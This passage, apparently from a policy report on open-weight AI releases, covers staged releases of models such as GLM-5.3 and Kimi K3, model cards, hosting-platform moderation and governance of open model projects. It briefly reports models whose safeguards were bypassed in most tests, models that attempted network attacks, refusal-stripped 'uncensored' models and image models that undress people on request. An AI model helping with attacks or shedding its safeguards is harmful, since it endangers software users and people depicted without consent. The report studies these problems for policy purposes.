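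A year later, on 15 April 2024, a team of Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, then removed it within about a day. They apologised and explained that they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required step that measures how readily a model produces abusive or offensive text. People had already downloaded the weights and soon reposted them on Hugging Face, which the model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed. The team promised to bring the model back as soon as it had finished the test, but months later it still had not brought it back.

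Microsoft's rule was strong enough to make the researchers withdraw their work, which is more than most release norms can do. But nobody checked that they had followed it until after they uploaded the files, and the same check a day earlier would have prevented the release.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set at the launch. The company said in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers to settle technical details and ensure a reliable rollout.

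The idea came from vLLM, an open-source project whose software runs large models efficiently. vLLM (2026) explained that developers are usually still changing a model, its documentation and its safety measures just before the launch, so volunteers who want their software to support the model on launch day have to work to a moving deadline. K3 was especially difficult because it stores the earlier parts of a conversation in an unusual way, and vLLM had to redesign part of its memory system. A gap after the launch gave the volunteers a finished model to work on and the public a definite date.

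K3 therefore had a hosted launch, selected testers and a public release, as a cautious staged release would, but the testers were there to make sure the software worked. The vLLM team hopes other developers will copy the arrangement. If they do, gaps of a week or two will become common for reasons unrelated to safety.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used the gap to test K3 for dangerous capabilities. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the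 best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the other test, K3 had to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, which is a drawback of testing before the weights are available. Moonshot published the weights four days later, and there is no sign that the results influenced the decision.

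### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks. The company wrote in its model card that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from post-training.

The improvement was partly deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the surprise was how much better it also became at exploiting them. Z.ai's scores fit that account. The figures for Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations, come from Baptista and Chen's reporting for Reuters.

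| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in source code and confirm them | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Complete attack-building tasks (869 in total) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 |

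Z.ai's ExploitBench figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are almost identical to those from the British and American testers, which is some reason to trust its figure for GLM-5.3.

Z.ai also had evidence from real software. It worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security firms including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of these were of medium to high severity. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high, which probably overstates their severity. Axios names the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software among the affected projects, but does not report how many flaws had been fixed when the weights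 were released.

Reports differ on who could use the model during the two weeks. Axios describes a programme that gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) says that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service had access on launch day, and the Chinese news site DoNews adds that all subscribers were included. Subscriptions started at $18 a month. The most likely explanation is that subscribers got a restricted version, since Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive security functions for verified users.

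On launch day, Z.ai said it would use the time to complete its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. According to DoNews, the aim was to limit the model's potential for attack while keeping its value for defence. The safeguards were systems that screened risky requests, systems that monitored the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it would be unable to control how people used or changed the model after publication.

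Z.ai released the weights on 28 August. (noze gives the date as 25 August, but the Chinese technology site IT Home reported on the 29th that Z.ai had announced the release the night before.) Z.ai said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking ability. The model card released with the weights contains no results from that evaluation, no description of any worst-case testing, and no explanation of whether the published weights differ from the version subscribers had been using.

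The CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym scores in the model card match those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the hardening did not reduce the model's ability to attack software, or Z.ai did not retest the hardened version. In both cases, readers have no evidence that the published model was less dangerous than the one that had worried the company.

GLM-5.2 had used an ordinary MIT licence rather than the one with the security review. Anthropic, a competitor, later published evidence on GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in between 64% and 100% of simulated tests. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks despite its safeguards. Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.3's safeguards before and after the two weeks.

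Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved, but thinks it notable that a company known for quick releases postponed one over hacking ability. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Wagner is not fully independent, since Concordia later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai. However, Moonshot's very different explanation a month earlier is consistent with what he said.

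### How to tell a stage from a delay

A pause before publication is a real stage if the developer uses it to decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish its criterion for release, gather evidence on whether it is met, and be willing to withhold the model if it isn't. No developer clearly did all of this for any of the five releases.

| Release | Criterion published beforehand | Evidence gathered | Possible "no" |
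|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A list of factors from May 2019, without thresholds | Substantial, and mostly public | Probably, at least until others published equivalents |
| LLaMA | Rules on who could apply, but none for wider release | Little before the leak | For each applicant, until the leak made refusals pointless |
| WizardLM-2 | An internal requirement | None on toxicity, because the team missed the test | Yes, but only after publication |
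| Kimi K3 | Only a date | Tests of the software, and an outside hacking test that Moonshot had not made a condition of release | No sign of one |
| GLM-5.3 | Only an approximate date | A safety evaluation with no published results | No sign of one |

GPT-2 comes closest, although it was by far the least dangerous of the recent models' predecessors and so the easiest to release slowly. GLM-5.3 does surprisingly badly, given that a company delayed its release for safety. Fasano and colleagues date CAISI's assessment of it to 17 September, 20 days after the public could first download the model. Government testers published their findings on Kimi K3 before its weights came out, even though Moonshot had not said it was holding them back for safety.

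Z.ai also knew how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking when it announced on 14 August that it would publish the weights in about two weeks. If that ability was not a reason to withhold them, the remaining tests could have changed the decision only by revealing something worse.

The delay may still have given defenders a useful head start. Z.ai offered to audit selected open-source projects and gave security partners early access, much as Thinking Machines recommends. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws in operating systems and get the fixes to users. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it. If a head start was the main purpose, a sensible criterion would have been the share of serious vulnerabilities that the affected projects had fixed.

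Outsiders can rarely be sure that a developer would have withheld a model that failed its tests, because a developer that always intended to publish looks much like one whose model passed them all. A fixed release date suggests that the developer may already have decided to publish. Developers can instead promise to announce a decision on a certain day, so that volunteers still know when to expect news. Z.ai, for instance, could have said that it would decide on 28 August and would publish the weights only if a version of the model with its refusals trained away stayed below a stated score on ExploitBench. Critics could then have argued about whether the score was too high, and everyone could have seen whether Z.ai kept to it.

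## Documenting a model and hosting its copies

Once the weights are public, other people decide what to do with them. The developer can still inform those people through the model card, and hosting platforms can make some copies harder to find or download.

### What the next developer needs to know

Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019. Some of them later moved to Hugging Face, where the card now fills much of a model's page. Suppose a housing charity finds a model there and wants to fine-tune it to answer tenants' questions. It needs the card to cover at least six things:

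| What the card should cover | Why the charity needs it |
|---|---|
| Training data | To see whether the model has learned any housing law from the right country, and how old that law is |
| Tests | To judge whether a high score came from tasks like its own |
| Known failures | If the model tends to invent court cases, a person must check its answers |
| Permitted uses | Some licences and policies restrict legal advice |
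| Safety training | Tenants may mention violence at home or suicide, and the charity should know how the developer trained the model to respond |
| Effects of fine-tuning | Training on tenancy documents may weaken the model's refusals, so the charity may have to test them again |

Safety training and the effects of fine-tuning matter more here than for a closed service, because the developer's filters don't come with the weights.

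### How complete cards are in practice

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that only 42.8% of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the undocumented ones had few users. By August 2025 the site had about 2 million models and 67% had a card, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). The median card was 238 words long, hardly enough to answer the charity's questions.

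Developers explain how to run a model better than they explain how they made it. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that about 80% of the models checked manually had no specific information about training. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% of a sample of 100 model cards covered the architecture, the test metrics and the computing power required, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses.

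The most popular models nearly all have cards now. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026:

| What they looked for | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 75.2% |
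| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is probably too high, because it appears to come from a keyword search with very broad terms. "Capabilities", for example, counts as a reference to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would be counted as containing safety information. Many of the genuine safety sections contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of a test or an observed failure.

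Among these 500 models, downloads had almost no relation to how much safety information the card contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many more safety terms than Alibaba did for Qwen. Users don't seem to reward thorough cards, and each company follows its own habits. Some developers may also have little to report, since RAND's review found that most open model families met none of its criteria for testing.

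### The safety card proposal

Chae and colleagues want developers to govern the later use of their models through three layers. The model card describes the model, an acceptable use policy sets out what people should not do with it, and the licence makes those limits legally binding.

At present the layers often conflict. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a developer who reads everything on a model's page would not learn that it exists. Most Qwen models in the sample also have an Apache 2.0 licence, which grants rights too broad to be compatible with such a policy.

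For the first layer, they propose a "safety card" that concentrates on where a model's behaviour came from. Its main parts are:

- the model's heritage, including any other model whose output or judgements the developer used in training;
- the safety training, stage by stage, and whether people or another AI model supplied the feedback;
- how the model responded to harmful requests, including indirect ones and ones that escalated over a conversation;
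- how much effort it took to bypass the safeguards, if the developer tested this;
- known failures, and what the developer did not test;
- a notice to anyone who makes a derivative.

The heritage section would give people who fine-tune a model information they can get only from its developer. If the developer trained the model on answers from a closed model, it may have acquired the closed model's habits of refusal and blind spots. The notice on derivatives is also useful because it warns that the card applies only to the original release, and that anyone who changes the model must update or replace the card. The charity would therefore have to test the tenants' version before publishing it, and could not reuse the original card unchanged.

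The card is less useful for the most serious dangers. It makes benchmark scores optional and has no entry for worst-case tests of a model's abilities in biology or hacking, so a developer could fill in every recommended section without running any such tests. The card does include a question about the most effective way to bypass the safeguards, but a detailed answer would help attackers.

It is also long, and a hobbyist who now writes 200 words is unlikely to complete several pages. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that forced disclosure often fails to help consumers, but expect developers to make better use of it than consumers do. They also accept that companies may describe themselves flatteringly, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

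Their plan for the legal layer is less promising. They would add an acceptable use policy to Apache 2.0, which would make the license nonfree by the four freedoms and hard to enforce for the same reasons as RAIL. A safety card, by contrast, doesn't restrict anyone's use of the model, so free software supporters have no reason in principle to object to it. Hosting platforms could encourage developers to adopt it by giving well-documented models a badge or a better place in search results.

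### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Civitai is a smaller site that specialises in image generation. Platforms can affect who finds a model and how easily people can use it.

| Tool | What the platform does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Makes users accept a licence and share their contact details | Pass the files on |
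| Labels and scans | Warns users about adult content or malicious code | Ignore the warning |
| Unranking | Makes a model less prominent on the site | Follow a direct link |
| Disabling hosted features | Turns off the online demo or one-click deployment | Download the model and run it |
| Removal | Takes the files down | Use saved copies or upload them elsewhere |
| Suspension | Closes the uploader's account | Open another account |

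Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025 and was still in force when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured it in August 2026. The policy prohibits sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and all sexual content involving minors. It also prohibits content designed to disrupt computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and the company may moderate other material as machine learning changes. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company chose consent as its central value because the law on AI was still developing.

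Civitai has a stricter rule about real people. Since May 2025 it has banned all models and images based on them, sexual or not. The ban covers private individuals as well as celebrities, according to Civitai's announcement, *Policy Update* (2025).

### GPT-4chan

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a gathering place for the far right. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to run a chatbot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) quotes a graduate student who entered a harmless sentence about climate change and got back an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

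Prominent researchers condemned the experiment as unethical and the model as likely to cause harm. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. The staff later decided to block access completely.

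Hugging Face published a content policy that August, with clear rules for comments but not yet for models. It extended the rules to models in June 2023, about a year after researchers had enforced a norm through the platform. Their disapproval had much less influence on Kilcher, who had presented the project as a prank and gained a large audience from it. Hugging Face had more reason to care what researchers thought because it depended on them to use its site.

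### Deepfake models on Civitai

A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. Someone can make deepfakes of a particular woman by fine-tuning an image model on photographs of her, and can then share the fine-tuned model, usually as a small add-on file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that the fine-tuning could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

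One study collected every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. It found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times. The subjects included someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The study then labelled by hand a separate sample of popular image models from Civitai and Hugging Face. Of the roughly 2,000 that depicted identifiable people, 96% depicted women.

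The researchers did not generate any images, so they could not measure how often people used the models for pornography. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "nude", though 14.5% had the tag "sexy". But uploaders had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, because Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample images on the model's page were not sexual.

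In the labelled sample, Civitai hosted 1,884 deepfake models and Hugging Face 197. Hugging Face's policy already required consent, which may have kept its number lower, but Civitai also had better tags for finding such models and a larger community of image makers. Civitai was able to enforce some rules. It strictly prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them.

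Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai decided to remove all models of real people. It had first stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Then its card processor cut it off from 23 May 2025, so users could no longer buy memberships or the site's currency for generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai announced the removal on 22 May, describing it as a requirement for continuing talks with new payment partners.

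404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* adds that the company cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Journalists had been exposing the problem for some time, and their reports may have influenced the payment companies. But Civitai imposed a full ban only when it was about to lose card payments. Tensor.Art, where many of Civitai's creators had moved, soon restricted pornography and celebrity models for the same reason, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

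Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before removing them. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found them through a separate archive site. That is about a seventh as many as Hawkins and colleagues had counted, although people probably saved others privately. When journalists reported a different group of deepfake models to Hugging Face in July 2025, it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

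### Models advertised as "uncensored"

In a count that ran to 9 September 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608 language models on Hugging Face whose names, tags or cards suggested that someone had removed their refusals. The models came from 1,303 accounts and had at least 43.1 million downloads. One search term was "roleplay", so the count includes some models that people made for fiction and games. Downloads also exceed the number of users, because one person may download a model several times.

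Twenty accounts were responsible for 85.8% of the downloads. Hugging Face could review those accounts without inspecting millions of models, but many of the largest also convert ordinary models to run on home computers, so suspending them would affect many people who have no interest in removing refusals. Users can also get around a gated download by finding a derivative on the same site, because its uploader doesn't have to require a login, even if the original developer did.

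Hugging Face does not ban models merely for lacking refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it hosted more than 6,500 such models under three common labels in July 2026. This search was narrower than the one in 2025, so the lower figure does not show a decline. In early October the company removed a model that its creator had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not respond to questions about why it treated them differently.

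Companies that run models for customers seem more cautious. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on many companies' servers, offered 529 models in October 2025, and only one was an uncensored derivative. Low demand may partly explain this, since people who want such a model often prefer to run it privately.

Hugging Face's rule against models "designed" for unauthorised access depends on the uploader's purpose, which the company often has to infer from the model's name and model card. An uploader can avoid the rule by deleting the word "cyberattack" and publishing the same weights. Moderating by description therefore gives people with dangerous models a reason to document them badly. A rule based on tests of the model would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face could hardly test 3 million models. It could start with the most-downloaded derivatives of models that are already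 good at hacking.

### What removal achieves

Removing a model does little to stop someone who already has a copy or the skill to make one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that this was different from making the results available to everyone. The Civitai figures support his distinction. The "Celebrity" models averaged about 430 downloads each, so one person could spend 15 minutes training a model and supply it to hundreds of people who hadn't trained one themselves.

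After Civitai's ban, casual users could no longer find those models by browsing tags on the site. The archive preserved thousands of files, but people had to know it existed and be able to run what they downloaded. These obstacles probably reduced casual use considerably, but there seems to be no count of downloads before and after the ban, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The ban also did little for someone whose classmate wants to make a fake nude of her, because Civitai usually has no model of her to remove. Online tools that need only one photograph are a greater danger to her. Hugging Face hosts many of these tools as "Spaces", demos that run in a browser.

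*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined the most-liked Spaces that generate images or video. A review of their code by an AI model found that only 3% checked their output and none checked what users submitted. The report also tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces on a synthetic picture of a person, and seven removed the person's clothes on request.

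The researchers then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable public figures, and the researchers could not tell how many of the other pictures showed real people. Visitors to a free image editor may not resemble Hugging Face's users in general, though the researchers had not advertised their Spaces for sexual content.

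Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the findings two days after they appeared. In her letter, from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), she noted that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. She asked it to explain those limits by 20 August.

A single filter for every Space may well be impractical, because outside developers write the programs and can build them in many ways. But Hugging Face could require popular image editors to include a check, and a standard check for explicit images already exists. The company has more control over a Space than over a downloaded model, since closing a Space stops everyone from using it there. Closing the worst image editors would therefore probably protect more people from casual abuse than deleting old celebrity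 models would.

### The case against platform power

Platforms write their own rules and don't always apply them evenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that Hugging Face removed models that could make the Chinese leader sing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. One of the company's founders justified a removal by saying that models made for "political purposes" broke the licence of the underlying software. This is a rare example of someone enforcing a use restriction, in this case against a joke about a head of state.

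Hugging Face publishes the removal requests it receives from governments and companies, but it redacted part of an August 2023 request about Xi Jinping. Gorwa and Veale found no request for another model it had removed, named after Winnie the Pooh, a common nickname for Xi. The company's policy at that time also covered anything that broke "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. If a platform follows that rule literally, the most restrictive government could decide what everyone else may download.

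Payment companies are even less accountable to the people who make models. Their pressure closed the gap in Civitai's rules, but the resulting ban also covers satire of politicians and harmless portraits of people who agreed to them. Hawkins and colleagues suggested requiring proof of consent, which would have been fairer than a total ban but more expensive to administer.

Removal can also take material away from researchers. GPT-4chan could have helped people building hate speech detectors, and a model without refusals can help researchers study how refusals work. Hawkins and colleagues could count deepfake models because Civitai hosted them openly with tags and download figures. The study would be much harder to repeat if the files were scattered across private archives. For models like GPT-4chan, a platform could block public downloads and give approved researchers access, although someone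 might leak the files, as happened with LLaMA. Restricted access would be a poor solution for a model of a real woman who never consented to it.

Developers who dislike Hugging Face's decisions can use another site, but they will find fewer users there. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also publishes open models, so after the sale it will have the final say over which of its competitors' models stay on the largest hosting platform.

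## Sharing control of an open model project

People who build on an open model rarely have a vote on how its developer runs the project, just as Hugging Face's users had no vote on its sale. A few projects have tried to involve outsiders before release, when the most important decisions are still undecided. Others publish nearly everything but let a small group make the decisions.

### What publishing the weights leaves out

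Someone has to control at least five kinds of decision in a model project:

| Decision | A typical question | What people can do once they have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whose writing should the model learn from? | Add new material through fine-tuning, but not reliably remove the old |
| Compute | Which training runs get the chips? | Pay for their own |
| Safety policy | Which requests should the model refuse, and which tests must it pass? | Change the refusals and run their own tests, after the release |
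| Release | Should the developer publish the model, and when? | Nothing, because the developer has already decided |
| Later changes | What will the next version be like? | Keep the old version or make a derivative |

Publishing the weights shares none of these decisions. It lets people react to them afterwards.

A dissatisfied group can copy a free software program's source code and continue developing it under new leadership, which programmers call forking. This possibility limits what any maintainer can impose. In 2010, developers who distrusted Oracle's plans for the office suite OpenOffice.org copied its code and continued the project as LibreOffice.

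People can easily copy a model's weights and fine-tune the copy, but few can afford to train the next generation of the model. If the developer stops publishing new versions, users must keep an ageing model or switch to somebody else's.

### Who decides in practice

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a 2025 study by Johan Linåker, Cailean Osborne and colleagues, looked at how 14 open language model projects work. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. They started from popular models on Hugging Face, noticed that this left out community-driven projects, and deliberately added some. One researcher sorted each interview into themes and another checked the result. They found five ways of organising a project:

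| Type of project | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Llama, SmolLM | The company's staff |
| Single research institute | OLMo, SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from partners and donors |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X | The partners, under a joint agreement |
| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | Pythia, Bielik, Aya | A core team, while volunteers lead some projects of their own |
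| Volunteers backed by a company | BLOOM | Working groups, with the company able to overrule them |

Participation generally widened after release, when outsiders fine-tuned the models, tested them and adapted them to new languages. Volunteer projects such as BigScience, which built BLOOM, were an exception because they involved many people from the earliest stages. Across the sample, outsiders had little part in post-training, when developers usually teach a model what to refuse, so the people who adapt a model rarely help to set its safety policy.

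The study covers mainly well-known, successful projects and relies on what their developers chose to tell the researchers. One of its four authors works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects studied. The study is better evidence of how these projects make decisions than of how common each arrangement is.

### BigScience

BigScience began with conversations between Hugging Face and the two organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Companies were training the largest language models privately, and the organisers wanted researchers everywhere to be able to shape one. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) describe the project from the inside in *BigScience*. More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace 365 people's contributions to the published results.

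The volunteers formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. Before acting on a decision, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone the decision directly affected and everyone with relevant expertise. The group chairs held regular calls so that, for example, the people gathering text knew what the people designing the model needed.

The project also wrote an ethical charter. Its drafters alternated live meetings with written comments, and found that few people joined in until there was a draft to argue about. Participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time for long ethical debates but gave them less room to dispute individual points. The charter's values included inclusivity, openness and responsibility, and according to *BLOOM* (2022) they guided the choice of data and the model's design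 and evaluation. *Stronger Together* (2023) describes how the charter also shaped BLOOM's licence, and how the model card supplied information about the model's abilities and limits.

Hugging Face nevertheless kept a lot of control. Linåker and colleagues report that between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full time, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that its chief scientific officer had the final say. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without them.

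The volunteers had real influence over which languages the model learned and what its licence allowed, but less over whether to publish it, because the project they had joined was set up to release a model publicly.

### BigCode and the programmers in its data

Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started BigCode in September 2022 to build open models that write computer code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) sets out who made which decisions and what the project cost. Working groups handled technical questions, and a steering committee led by one person from each company broke ties as a last resort. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants. They were specialists, since applicants needed a professional research background and time to spare.

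The companies had also made some important choices before anyone else joined. ServiceNow had spent several months collecting code from GitHub, and the organisers had chosen the main technical goal.

BigCode was more unusual in giving people outside the project a say in whether it used their code. Its dataset, The Stack, contained code by a vast number of programmers who had never heard of BigCode. The team kept only code whose licence seemed to allow broad reuse, but many programmers had chosen those licences before anyone trained models on code. BigCode therefore built a tool called "Am I in The Stack", which let people look up their code and ask for it to be left out of future versions.

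Few did, according to *SantaCoder* (2023), the governance card and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024):

| Model | Deadline for requests | Who had opted out | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 31 October 2022 | 9 people | 138 repositories (collections of code) |
| StarCoder | February 2023 | 44 people | Their repositories |
| StarCoder2 | 20 November 2023 | 91 users and organisations | 1,561 repositories, containing 22,066 files |

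The StarCoder2 team scanned 654 million files for malicious code. It also removed files at programmers' request, about three for every 100,000 it scanned.

These numbers don't show that everyone else consented. BigCode publicised the tool on social media and at events, but most programmers probably missed this. It also held interviews and workshops with 50 people, none of whom wanted to opt out. They came from research organisations and open-data events, though, and were probably more sympathetic than most. Some people who opted out objected that BigCode should have asked permission first. Others thought it unfair to use their code without paying them.

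Opting out also had limited effect. Anyone may copy openly licensed code into another repository, and *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that these copies are hard to find and remove. A request made after training does not change the finished model. But programmers gained some control over whether their code was used for training without joining the project, and BigCode published enough for others to see how little they used that control.

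### Non-profit laboratories and public institutions

EleutherAI, the group that built open replicas of GPT-3, lets volunteers start research projects on its Discord server and sometimes lead official ones when the staff are too busy. But a core team controls its two main software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them. EleutherAI's representative told Linåker and colleagues that the team values the community's input, but that "we are the decision makers". Thousands of people depend on the testing library, and a careless change could break their work.

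Ai2, a research institute, runs OLMo with its own staff in charge of training. Outsiders influence the project mainly through what they discover. Some researchers found that certain strings of text made language models fail in odd ways, apparently because the strings were too rare in the training data. This explanation was easier to check on OLMo because Ai2 had published its data, and Ai2 then used the finding to improve its models. The researchers didn't need a formal role in the project to have this influence, but Ai2 was free to ignore their finding.

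Public institutions spread control across organisations more than across individuals. Ten German organisations built the model Teuken-7B in the OpenGPT-X project, and their grant agreement gave each a defined role. Apertus belongs to a similar partnership between two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The wider Swiss AI Initiative has a steering committee, and engineers and researchers from the three institutions keep the model up to date, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July and promised regular updates.

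That commitment is valuable to people who cannot train a successor themselves. Swiss taxpayers can also complain to the politicians who fund the institutions, an option Llama's users don't have. But this is a slow and indirect way to influence a safety policy, and it isn't available to people in other countries.

### Companies and foundations

Company laboratories share the least before release. Meta's representative told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and published about 60,000 fine-tuned versions. Developers could send Meta requests, but Meta decided which to act on. An engineer at Ant Group, a Chinese company, could not even apply for a Llama licence because his identity documents showed he was in mainland China.

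Some companies consult outsiders before release but choose whom to ask. Hugging Face gave several start-ups unfinished versions of SmolLM and used their feedback in post-training.

A foundation can keep any one company from controlling a shared project. Meta gave PyTorch, the software most developers use to build and train models, to the Linux Foundation, so Meta's competitors can rely on it with less fear that Meta will change it to suit itself. The foundation's AI branch also hosts RWKV, a family of open language models.

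But most of what foundations govern in AI is software, and controlling the software doesn't let them control what people train with it. When Meta transferred PyTorch to a foundation, for example, nobody else gained a say over Llama. A foundation that wanted to govern a leading model would need chips, data and a staff able to train it, or a company willing to accept its decisions.

### Debian's vote on language models

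Debian's developers dropped their 2025 proposal on AI models without a vote, but in August 2026 they voted on whether contributors may use language models in their work for the project. *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a first draft from February, borrowed from guidelines by the Linux Foundation, Fedora and Matplotlib. The final ballot had eight options, each with several sponsors.

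Debian uses a Condorcet method. Voters rank the options, and the count treats every pair as a separate contest. An option must first beat "None of the above", and it wins if it also beats every other option that remains. Option 1 would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its basic commitments, so it needed three times as many votes as "None of the above". Debian published these results:

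| Option | What it proposed | Votes for and against, compared with "None of the above" | Votes for and against, compared with option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI-assisted contributions in the Social Contract | 144–257 (failed) | 115–287 |
| 2 | Allow them on conditions, including disclosure of substantial use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3 | Reject language models as far as practical | 176–230 (failed) | 127–272 |
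| 4 | Allow them, but label the work and hold contributors responsible | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5 | Allow them under existing standards, with voluntary disclosure | 281–126 | Won |
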